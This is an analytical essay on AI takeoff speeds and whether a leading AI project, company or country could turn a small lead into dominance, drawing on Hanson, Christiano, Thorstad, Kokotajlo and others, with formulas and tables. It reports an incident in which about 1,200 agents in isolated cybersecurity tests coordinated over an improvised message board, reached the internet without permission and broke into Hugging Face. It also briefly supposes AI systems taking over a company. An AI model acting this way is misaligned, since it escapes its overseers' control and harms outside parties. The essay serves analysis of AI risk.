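In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating, on a blog they shared, whether one small project could outpace the rest of the world. Hanson argued that a mind is a large collection of tools and facts, and that no single innovation improves all of them at once. He therefore expected AI to advance as economies do, through many small innovations by many teams that trade and copy one another's results. A project that tried to make everything for itself would fall behind those that traded.

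Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could produce a general ability to learn and reason. His main evidence was that fairly small evolutionary changes to an ape's brain gave people the ability to do mathematics, build reactors and fly to the Moon, although evolution had selected for none of these. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness either, whereas companies try to make AI useful at every stage, so an AI that is only partly successful should already be partly useful.

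*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, distinguishes the positions by their answers to four questions. According to its summary, Hanson also expects growth that is extremely fast by ordinary standards.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will there be a jump around human level even without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
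| How fast will the economy grow afterwards? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling in weeks to months | Doubling in years or longer |
| Will many systems have comparable abilities? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The likelihood of a fast takeoff depends heavily on how many breakthroughs remain. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* counts three major paradigms in AI so far (hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs. The last breakthrough could advance AI a long way if fewer than ten remain, but each adds little if dozens remain. The exception is a "missing gear", a last part without which the others are nearly useless. For example, a computer emulation of a human brain that is 99 percent complete presumably has far less than 99 percent of the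 brain's abilities.

Large language models provide evidence for both sides. They count against Hanson's picture of the mind, since they acquired their knowledge of law, chemistry and programming through one general training method rather than having it typed in piece by piece. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes a commentator who concedes that this part of Hanson's forecast has fared badly but sees nothing "challenging the basic economics." Hanson looks better on the economics, since the training method needed an enormous body of human writing and vast computing power, later gains came from many improvements to data, chips and training, and several companies now sell systems of similar ability.

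The evidence up to 2026 makes a takeoff from a small project's single secret insight look unlikely. It does not rule out a fast takeoff, because millions of AIs doing research might find many small improvements very quickly. Whether they could depends on how fast the improvements get harder to find.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and the remaining ones take more effort. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the power of their hardware about every two years, but the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that the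 difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so giving the work to an AI would not remove it.

He uses the same evidence against Bostrom's case for explosive growth. In one illustration, Bostrom assumed that roughly constant effort had doubled computer capacity every 18 months, which would imply that AI gets easier to improve as it gets better. Intelligence would then double in 7.5 months, grow a thousandfold in 17.9 months and become infinite at 18 months. But the effort had grown, and correcting for that growth shows that hardware became harder to improve.

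Thorstad is right about this, and the newer models of an intelligence explosion allow for it. The question for them is whether the research workforce grows fast enough to make up for the rising difficulty, which is what the returns to research effort, $r$, measure. His best example passes that test easily. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings of hardware. An eighteenfold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of hardware:

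$$r \approx \frac{43/2}{\log_2 18} \approx \frac{21.5}{4.2} \approx 5$$

Ideas about chips became much harder to find, yet $r$ was still far above 1. The figure for researchers alone would be lower, because the effort in these data includes spending on equipment, as Chan and colleagues note. For AI software the central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, so a much smaller error could mean that the true value is below 1.

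Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, and this objection is harder to answer. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. If intelligence responds to better software in the same way, a large gain in efficiency may produce only a modest gain in ability.

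One reply is that "linear" depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten times as much as their opponent. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. A second reply is that the feedback loop can run on a growing number of AI researchers, even if no individual researcher gets smarter. This keeps the loop going, but it does not show that the result would be far beyond human level. How research ability grows with software efficiency is still unknown.

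Thorstad also argues that a period of rapid growth is weak evidence of how long the growth will last. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population to infinity in 2026. By 2019, the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for supporting a claim about endless self-improvement with one case from the early days of computing, when few of the easy ideas had been found. The same objection applies to the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, which covers about a year at one company.

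However, he argues against growth that lasts until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He allows that falling research productivity may not be a severe obstacle to progress "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge." A takeoff that compressed five or ten years of progress into one would require weaker assumptions than the hypothesis he attacks, and the evidence since 2024 has weakened his case against such a takeoff.

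### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and other work needs the same chips, which limits how much AI can speed up research. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a 2025 review of a scenario with that title, raises this objection. In the scenario, a company runs 200,000 copies of an AI that can do any coding task better than the company's best engineer, and its research becomes five times as fast. The reviewer accepts that such a system is coming but estimates a speedup of between 20 percent and threefold, because companies already have more ideas than they can test.

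Small tests need little computing power, but their results may not carry over to large models. The reviewer had heard from one source that a change to a model's design may have to pass tests at ten or twelve scales before a company uses it in its next main training run, and each test can take days or weeks. The review also quotes a researcher who had worked on Google's Gemini models and guessed that ten times the computing power would have made that work five times as fast. If so, the pace of progress is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the 0.7. If labour accounts for the remaining 0.3, ten times as many researchers would only double the pace.

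Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how large the tests have to be. Suppose a test is useful only if it uses at least one percent of the computing power of the largest training run. Then better software doesn't increase the number of useful tests the developer can run. A method that makes all training twice as efficient halves the computing power needed for a given test, but it also lets the developer train a more capable model on the same chips, and a useful test still needs one percent of the computing power of that larger run. Adding a million AI researchers wouldn't increase the number of useful tests either. But if tests of a fixed size are informative enough, the same method doubles the number of tests the developer can run, and the extra researchers can make use of them.

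Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu investigated in 2025 whether a software-driven explosion could happen without more chips. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest it is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The data do not show whether they must, because companies have increased their staff, their experiments and their largest runs at the same time. Nobody has seen what happens when research labour multiplies while the stock of chips stays fixed.

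Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and more research might improve the predictions. AI systems that choose experiments better would waste fewer chips, and some advances in algorithms need no experiments at all. But Tadepalli calculates that growth in experimental computing power explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, which is what one would expect if tests were the main constraint. Of all the objections to fast progress in AI software, the need to run experiments looks strongest in 2026. Companies hold most of the figures that could settle the question, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring reports on how research budgets divide between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

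Training data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Training on problems with checkable answers avoids this shortage in mathematics and programming. Much of AI research offers similarly quick feedback, but fields such as biology may not.

### Slow tasks and long training runs

Even with plenty of chips, a process can go no faster than its slowest necessary part allows. Thorstad takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast and the rest of the work takes as long as before, then

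$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If nine-tenths of research work goes ten times as fast, research as a whole goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if that nine-tenths took no time at all, research would go only ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before. Choosing which research direction to pursue might be one of the tasks that remain slow.

If a tenth of the work stays slow, the maximum speed-up is tenfold, which many people would still call a fast takeoff. The limit rises as AI takes over more tasks, reaching a hundredfold if only one percent of the work stays slow. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Tom Davidson and others, which found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how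 much they would slow everything else. METR found that the most important parts of model training at Anthropic still depend on people, so some of these tasks matter a great deal at present.

Training runs also limit the speed of a takeoff, since they can take three months or more. At that rate a developer gets at most four generations of models a year, however brilliant its AI researchers are. But the developer can keep improving a finished model with further training, and more efficient methods shorten the time needed to reach a given level of capability. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, it could reproduce in nine days a model that originally took 90. However, a company that wants its next model to be much better will use at least part of that gain for a more ambitious run.

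Long training runs make it hard to believe that a takeoff could happen in minutes or days, as Bostrom thought possible. They are a weaker objection to a takeoff over several months, because a few large steps, with smaller improvements between them, might be enough.

### The physical world sets the pace

Tests outside the computer are even slower. Chemists need days or weeks to make a new drug molecule, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. Luuk turned this familiar objection into a simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (November 2026).

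Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, models research as a search through hypotheses. There are 100 that might be useful, some of which a researcher can test only after confirming others, and in most scenarios there are also three or nine useless ones for each of these. Intelligence is the probability $q$ of picking the best available hypothesis. Otherwise the researcher picks at random. A test takes the same time whoever runs it, one unit in digital work and 100 in physical work. If a share $p$ of the available hypotheses is productive, a researcher with intelligence $q_1$ finds the next productive one faster than a researcher with intelligence $q_0$ by a factor of

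$$M=\frac{q_1+(1-q_1)p}{q_0+(1-q_0)p}$$

$M$ is close to 1 when almost everything is productive, because a random choice then works nearly as well as a clever one, and it approaches $q_1/q_0$ when almost nothing is productive. Luuk sets $q$ at 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligent one, so the speed-up cannot exceed nine. Some scenarios add ten checkpoints, where a test takes 5 or 20 times as long because somebody has to authorise it. The table gives the average time, over 100 runs, to make every available gain.

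| Scenario | Ordinary | Superintelligent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no useless hypotheses | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, many useless hypotheses | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital work, little initial knowledge | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same with checkpoints | 146 | 52 | 2.8 |
| Physical work, little initial knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same with checkpoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

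Luuk uses these results to pose a dilemma for anyone who predicts a fast takeoff. If the remaining tasks are easy, superintelligence makes the work only 1.8 times as fast. If they are hard, superintelligence helps a lot, but mainly because the ordinary researcher wastes so much time. In physical work, even the superintelligent researcher needs 979 units, since each necessary test still takes 100. A superintelligence could therefore have a large advantage over people and still make slow progress.

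The speed-ups are weak evidence, because the ceiling of nine follows from the values Luuk chose for $q$. With a baseline of 0.009 instead, superintelligence makes physical work 55 times as fast. The easy side of the dilemma is also less comforting than it may seem, because if most of the knowledge for some catastrophe already exists and the last steps are easy, they will not take long even if superintelligence barely speeds them up.

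Everything else depends on the fixed time per test, which Luuk calls the model's strongest structural commitment. A superintelligent researcher might invent instruments that make later tests much quicker, or make some tests unnecessary through reasoning. Luuk answers that a new method needs testing too, and that running many experiments in parallel does not shorten the ones that depend on earlier results. Both points are fair, but he grants that better instruments could have this effect and that the simulation leaves it out.

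He also makes an exception for digital work, where each test takes almost no time, even if the search is large and full of dead ends. Much of AI research fits this description, apart from its long training runs. The simulation is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion in software. It counts against the idea that a superintelligence could quickly develop new physical technology, such as the molecular manufacturing that Bostrom thought it would want. The physical objection has held up well on this narrower point, and progress in AI software up to 2026 has not weakened it.

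### Adoption is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet rather than as a new species. They expect it to transform the world too, but over decades.

One objection to a fast takeoff is that a new capability takes time to have wide effects. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. A large language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses one is an innovation. Diffusion happens as people take up the product and change how they work. Each step takes time. Factory owners needed decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their factories around them. Narayanan also stresses the gap between models and products, since tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it is useful. The gap remained in 2026, when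 Chan and colleagues noted that success on benchmarks can fail to raise productivity in real work.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will begin to improve itself in the next two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will do things that today's calculations of their limits rule out. This answers Narayanan and Kapoor only if the intelligence explosion happens, which they doubt. *ai is not normal technology* replies more modestly that effects can arrive gradually at first and still be unlike those of any earlier technology. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their thesis is a causal account of how AI and society affect each other and does not depend on any particular forecast. They add that they reject fast takeoff and so see no need to picture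 the world beyond the period they discuss.

The causal account may be correct for most of the economy but not for AI companies, where a fast takeoff would begin. An AI company can use a new model in its own research before releasing it, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt it. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic. Slow adoption elsewhere would affect the speed premise only if AI had to learn from real use to improve. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises that possibility by asking whether anyone can develop human-level AI in an ivory tower. If not, companies will need access to real workplaces, and AI progress will slow to something closer to the pace of diffusion.

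An AI system that escapes its operators' control does not need customers either. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, about 1,200 of its agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Slow adoption limits what people do with AI, and the forecast that adoption would be slow has held up for ordinary businesses. But slow adoption offers much less protection against systems that gain unauthorized access.

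## How a lead could bring dominance when progress is gradual

Critics of a fast takeoff expect AI to improve over several years at many companies, without sudden jumps. If they are right, the leader won't get the burst of growth that Bostrom expected to put it too far ahead for rivals to catch up. To dominate, it would need another way to turn a small lead into a large one.

### A small group against the rest of the world

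Christiano argued in 2014 that a lead usually does not bring dominance when progress is gradual. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. The group also has a reason to sell or lease its inventions, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. In wartime a country must weigh these gains against the danger of strengthening its enemy. Even then it can share with allies, and Christiano expected coalitions to grow until at most a handful of factions remained.

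In his contribution to Katja Grace's reading group, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even that might not be enough, since ten thousand times a billion dollars is ten trillion, about an eighth of world output at the time. Christiano called this a modest fraction in a later comment. A thousandfold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. A project with a hundred billion dollars would need to become only a hundred times as productive to reach the same ten trillion.

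One reader replied that the team could aim at a smaller target than the world economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or could steal wealth faster than the world creates it. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, which also requires large investments in personnel and equipment. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant AI firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world without serious repercussions.

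Christiano did see one way around the arithmetic. If AI research suddenly went from a small part of the economy to the most valuable part, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent. But the change would have to be fast and take most people by surprise, since a slow change would give others time to invest in the same resources. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as an exception.

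### Getting ahead without out-innovating the world

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader could dominate even in a gradual takeoff. He started from Christiano's own forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo believed that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a great power thirty years ahead of all others could have taken over the world. If he was right and progress is now ten times as fast, a three-year lead could be enough, because it would cover the same amount of progress. At a hundred times the speed, a lead of less than four months could be enough. Leads of this length are fairly common in technology, so the leading AI project might well have one.

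The usual objection is that no project could get so far ahead, because it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which several projects make discoveries and decide whether to publish each one or keep it secret. A project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 public discoveries. The leader has 100 private ones, and each of nine rivals has 50. If each project's speed is proportional to the number of discoveries it can use, the leader can use 1,100 and is about 5 percent faster than a rival, which can use 1,050. Together, the nine rivals still make more than eight times as many discoveries as the leader, but none can use the others' private discoveries, so none catches up. The leader's private stock grows fastest, and the leader also benefits from everything its rivals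 publish.

The leader has to keep its discoveries private for several years, so it cannot sell them freely. Kokotajlo thought investors or a parent company could cover the cost. DeepMind, for example, had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research would. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thought it was much harder to keep secrets inside a whole economy than inside one AI project.

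Rivals might respond by pooling their research. Kokotajlo expected such a coalition to be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because he thought AI progress depended heavily on rare, talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would in effect be another project, which might get far enough ahead to dominate. He put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more, even if Christiano's forecast was correct.

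Kokotajlo also sketched how this might happen: the leading companies stop publishing, and the leader's one-year lead shrinks to six months midway through the takeoff. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. This looks like a slip, since six months at 10 to 100 times the speed equal 5 to 50 years. For a six-month lead to equal thirty years, progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

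### Lead in ideas and lead in time

A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed a more serious mistake, which he thought none of his critics had caught. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A lead in ideas is the number of discoveries the leader has and the follower lacks, while a lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. The toy model shows that a lead in ideas can grow, but the argument also needed a lead in time to last for years while progress sped up, which the model does not show.

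Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, three seconds apart. When both are doing 10 metres per second, they are 30 metres apart. Once both are doing 30 metres per second, they are 90 metres apart, though the second car is still three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself, the follower accelerates just as the leader did, only later.

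Public research speeds up every project at once, like a wind pushing both cars from behind. If the wind takes them both from 10 to 30 metres per second at the same moment, they stay 30 metres apart, but the second car now covers that distance in one second instead of three. Kokotajlo imagined a leader that makes 10 percent of its new discoveries in-house and gets the rest from public sources. Its lead in ideas grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

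He concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, it will find a three-year lead very hard to keep during a takeoff, almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

A simple formula shows how much the correction matters. Measure the lead in years of progress at the old pace, meaning the pace before AI sped things up:

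$$\text{lead} = h + sVT$$

Here $h$ is the starting lead in years, $V$ is the factor by which progress has sped up, $T$ is how many years the speedup lasts, and $s$ is the share of new progress that only the leader has. For example, a starting lead of one year, a takeoff of three years and Kokotajlo's share of 10 percent give $h = 1$, $T = 3$ and $s = 0.1$.

| | V = 10 | V = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting lead, in old-pace years | 1 | 1 |
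| Added during the takeoff | 3 | 30 |
| Final lead, in old-pace years | 4 | 31 |
| Lead that Kokotajlo's argument requires | 30 | 30 |
| Lead in time at the start | 12 months | 12 months |
| Lead in time at the end | about 5 months | about 4 months |

The last row comes from the follower's speed. At $V = 10$ the follower gets nine-tenths of the new progress, so it advances nine old-pace years every year. It needs four-ninths of a year, or about five months, to make up a lead of four old-pace years.

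In both columns the leader's advantage grows in ideas but shrinks in time. At $V = 10$ the leader falls far short of the thirty years it needs. At $V = 100$ it barely reaches them, and with the same starting lead, share and duration, any speed below about 97 would be too slow. With the correction, Kokotajlo's conclusion therefore holds only near the top of Christiano's range.

Even this overstates the lead, because the formula ignores whatever the follower discovers and keeps secret. If the follower's secret discoveries were worth as much as the leader's, the lead would stay at one old-pace year. The follower could make that up in about five weeks at $V = 10$ and in less than four days at $V = 100$.

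Speed and duration appear in the formula only as a product. Three years at ten times the old pace and four months at ninety times the old pace both bring thirty old-pace years of progress. If 10 percent of that progress is available only to the leader, the leader gains three old-pace years in either case. So as long as most progress is public, a faster takeoff doesn't in itself give the leader a bigger lead in ideas. The lead is bigger only if the takeoff brings more total progress or increases the share that only the leader has.

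If nobody shares anything, the speed of progress matters a great deal, because a follower that starts a year late stays a year behind. That year equals 10 years of progress at the old pace when $V = 10$, and 100 years when $V = 100$. A one-year lead reaches the thirty-year mark once progress is thirty times as fast.

However, a project that cannot use everyone else's discoveries may speed up much less. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research as a network of groups that pass advances to one another. In one scenario, rival blocs compete globally, and none can sustain a self-improvement loop alone, so the loop continues only because advances still pass between the leading blocs. In the model, separation between organisations can keep the gains from self-improvement inside one of them, but it can also leave each with too little to keep accelerating. The scenarios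 illustrate mechanisms and are not forecasts of how real institutions would behave.

The formula also assumes that dominance depends on the lead in ideas, measured in years of progress at the old pace. A reader of the review suggested this approach, and Kokotajlo agreed that it would probably be better than his own model, which started with a lead in time and then reduced the time needed for dominance. He thought historical data could support the idea if they showed that the years needed for dominance had fallen in step with the rise in discoveries per year, but he did not have such data.

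### How the growth curve changes the gap

The faster AI is improving, the larger the gap in capability that a given lead in time produces. If capability doubles every year, a leader with a six-month lead is $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.4, times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader $2^6 = 64$ times as capable.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 at a factor of 700, or one doubling about every nine months. At this rate, a six-month lead makes the leader's algorithms about 1.6 times as good as the follower's. Chan and colleagues use a more recent doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency, which raises the ratio to about 2.5.

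The ratio between the two projects' capabilities stays the same as long as the doubling time does. If both projects double their capability every month, a leader with a six-month lead is 64 times as capable after one year and still 64 times as capable after five, though the absolute difference keeps growing. The ratio grows only if the doubling time falls or the leader gets further ahead in time.

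Ord warns that self-improving AI could widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If growth in his equations approaches a vertical asymptote, the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's has no upper limit, because the leader's capability goes to infinity while that of a rival six months behind is still finite. Real growth would stop short of infinity, but the ratio could become very large first.

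The ratio between the leader's capability and a follower's can also grow without limit when there is no vertical asymptote. Under Ord's equation $dA/dt = A\log A$, with time in years, a follower six months behind is at about 66 when the leader reaches 1,000, a ratio of 15. When the leader reaches a million, the ratio is about 230.

These differences matter for the common claim that even a small lead in an AI race becomes insurmountable once AI does the research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) surveys this claim as part of what it calls the dominance doctrine. As the paper describes the doctrine, automated research makes progress compound exponentially, so any gap must grow at an increasing rate. Among the statements it quotes is Anthropic's prediction, in a pitch deck, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far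 ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

Exponential growth is not enough to make this true, because it leaves both the ratio and the lead in time unchanged. How the ratio changes depends on the returns to research effort, $r$. The following table uses the equation for fully automated research with $\beta = 1$ and a first doubling of 12 months. The two projects follow the same curve six months apart and share nothing. Each entry is the ratio of the leader's software quality to the follower's.

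| Leader's software, compared with the start | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as good | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 16 times | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 256 times | 1.1 | 1.4 | 11 |
| 1,024 times | 1.1 | 1.4 | 32 |

At $r = 1.5$ the claim looks right. The follower stays six months behind, but its software gets worse and worse compared with the leader's. At $r = 0.8$ each doubling takes longer than the last, so a six-month lead gives a smaller and smaller advantage, and the follower nearly catches up without copying anything. Most estimates of $r$ for AI research can't rule out values below 1, so nobody knows which column is closest to reality. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also notes that, according to studies of past progress, better algorithms don't produce self-sustaining acceleration without additional feedback loops.

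Even at $r = 1.5$, the leader has to prevent its rivals from using its work. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* gives the example of OpenAI using GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. If OpenAI then released GPT-8, a rival could use it to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop the earlier models. People who replied to Whitfill suggested that a company would use its best models internally and sell weaker or narrower ones. That would reduce the problem, but the company would lose some income.

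Some supporters state the idea more carefully. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues also quote, finds it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive if a rapid intelligence explosion occurs. His version therefore needs the speed premise again. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the idea to argue for limits on chip exports to China. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important*, he sees "at least the possibility" that a temporary American lead could become durable, because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems.

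This weaker claim is reasonable. A small lead could become very large if $r$ stays well above 1 for long enough and followers cannot copy the leader's work. Even then, the lead might not be large enough for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over competitors with today's AI, but not over competitors that are only slightly behind.

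### Countries and companies

A country could meet Christiano's challenge more easily than a company could, because it starts with a larger share of the world's resources. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone.

The argument has the same form as the one about software. American output is now about eight times British output, and if both economies grow at the same exponential rate, it will stay eight times as large. But AI and robots could let a country turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output and so more labour. Growth might then speed up as an economy gets bigger. If so, the larger economy would grow faster and eventually produce almost everything. However, most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

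Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If all the other countries traded among themselves, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies already have that much. The United States might reach that share alone by leading in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

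The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology. Companies in the leading country would want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and the government would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

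In a scenario described in an appendix, a single company becomes dominant by first gaining a monopoly on the most advanced AI and then acquiring more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival catches up in AI, its capital would have to double every month to exceed everyone else's, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. The essay's estimate of the doubling time soon after AI reaches human level is about a year, which would bring the company to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. According to a later note, fast enough doubling is more plausible if the company starts after a software intelligence explosion.

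Kokotajlo took a stronger view when debating the essay with Tom Davidson in the comment thread *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that if progress runs a hundred times as fast, a six-month lead corresponds to about fifty years of military progress. He thought this might let even a country as small as Israel outgrow the world, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

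This resembles the 2019 calculation, but its assumptions differ. Kokotajlo was now imagining an intelligence explosion in which the leader makes most of the progress itself, and followers with human researchers or weaker AI cannot copy it nearly as fast. A lead in time can then last even as progress speeds up. The argument is consistent with his retraction, but it no longer describes a gradual takeoff spread over many developers.

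Davidson agreed that a six-month lead could be a huge advantage in such a takeoff. He estimated that the leader would have about a million times as much effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. That implies effective compute doubling about every nine days. He guessed that this lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter.

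But he pointed out that the gap would close again. When the software explosion runs out of improvements, the leader's AI stops pulling away, and the followers have nearly equal AI some months later. If building the new factories and robots takes many more years, the followers still have time to catch up. Kokotajlo accepted that in that case they might catch up, or almost catch up. But he expected the industrial growth to overlap with the growth in software, so that by the time the followers had equally good AI, the leader would already have most of the productive capacity that mattered.

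### What Kokotajlo kept

After the retraction, Kokotajlo still thought, as he had in 2019, that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage during a gradual takeoff, and that leads of this length were reasonably common. But he no longer expected such a lead to survive the takeoff. One reader of the review thought this changed only the details. Kokotajlo replied that a gradual takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage, but that his argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion. The shared acceleration works more strongly against any single leader when progress is more widely spread.

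He found this hard to reconcile with history, where he saw many rapid takeovers and a growing concentration of power. In the discussion of the review, he said that a decisive advantage was still probably more likely now than in the past, because spying and copying might not speed up as much as AI research. He was unsure whether this would offset the shrinking of leads in time.

The exchange also narrowed Kokotajlo's disagreement with Christiano. Kokotajlo was surprised that Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter and shorter periods as progress accelerated. Christiano's doubts were about smaller entities such as companies. But Kokotajlo had imagined a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying and activism that AI had made more effective, perhaps with some illegal methods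 as well, and never by defeating the United States in a war. In his usual version of this scenario, AI systems that the company had built or bought would already have taken over the company.

Christiano's calculation about productivity doesn't apply to this route, because a company that gains control of a government can use the government's army and tax revenue without first outproducing the world. The company still needs some advantage over everyone else trying to influence the same government, including competitors with similar AI.

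Kokotajlo also thought that a takeoff could last several years and still be very uneven. He guessed that a single corporation would probably gain a decisive advantage if 30 percent of the strategically relevant research happened there at the beginning. He gave no calculation, but the guess can be tested with the formula above. With a one-year starting lead, a three-year takeoff and $s = 0.3$, the final lead is 10 old-pace years at $V = 10$ and 91 at $V = 100$. It reaches the required 30 old-pace years at about $V = 32$.

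A company with this share would also extend its lead in time, from 12 months to about 17 at $V = 10$ and about 16 at $V = 100$. In a three-year takeoff, a one-year lead stays constant if the company's share is a little under a quarter. By this test, the guess is plausible for about the upper three-quarters of Christiano's range of speeds.

But $s$ counts only the progress that nobody else has. When a company does 30 percent of the research, its rivals will make some of the same discoveries independently and learn others from its products. If they obtain two-thirds of what it finds, $s$ falls back to 0.1.

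## What lengthens and shortens the leader's lead

If rivals soon learn most of what the leader discovers, its lead, measured in time, shrinks as progress accelerates. So whether one project can stay well ahead, as the lead premise requires, depends on how much of its research it can keep secret and whether it has advantages that rivals cannot copy.

### What helps a leader pull away

A company that keeps its best model for internal use gives its researchers better tools than anyone else has and prevents rivals from training their own models on its answers. But it also loses money from sales that would pay for chips.

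More chips make research faster, though less than proportionally. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. If their AI systems were equally capable, this might make the American laboratory's research 1.9 times as fast. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, a company would need roughly four times a rival's computing power to work twice as fast.

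Money and chips also attract talent. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), observes that many Chinese researchers move to American laboratories, which offer higher salaries, talented colleagues and much more computing power. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* likewise lists talent and investment among the things a known leader gets more easily.

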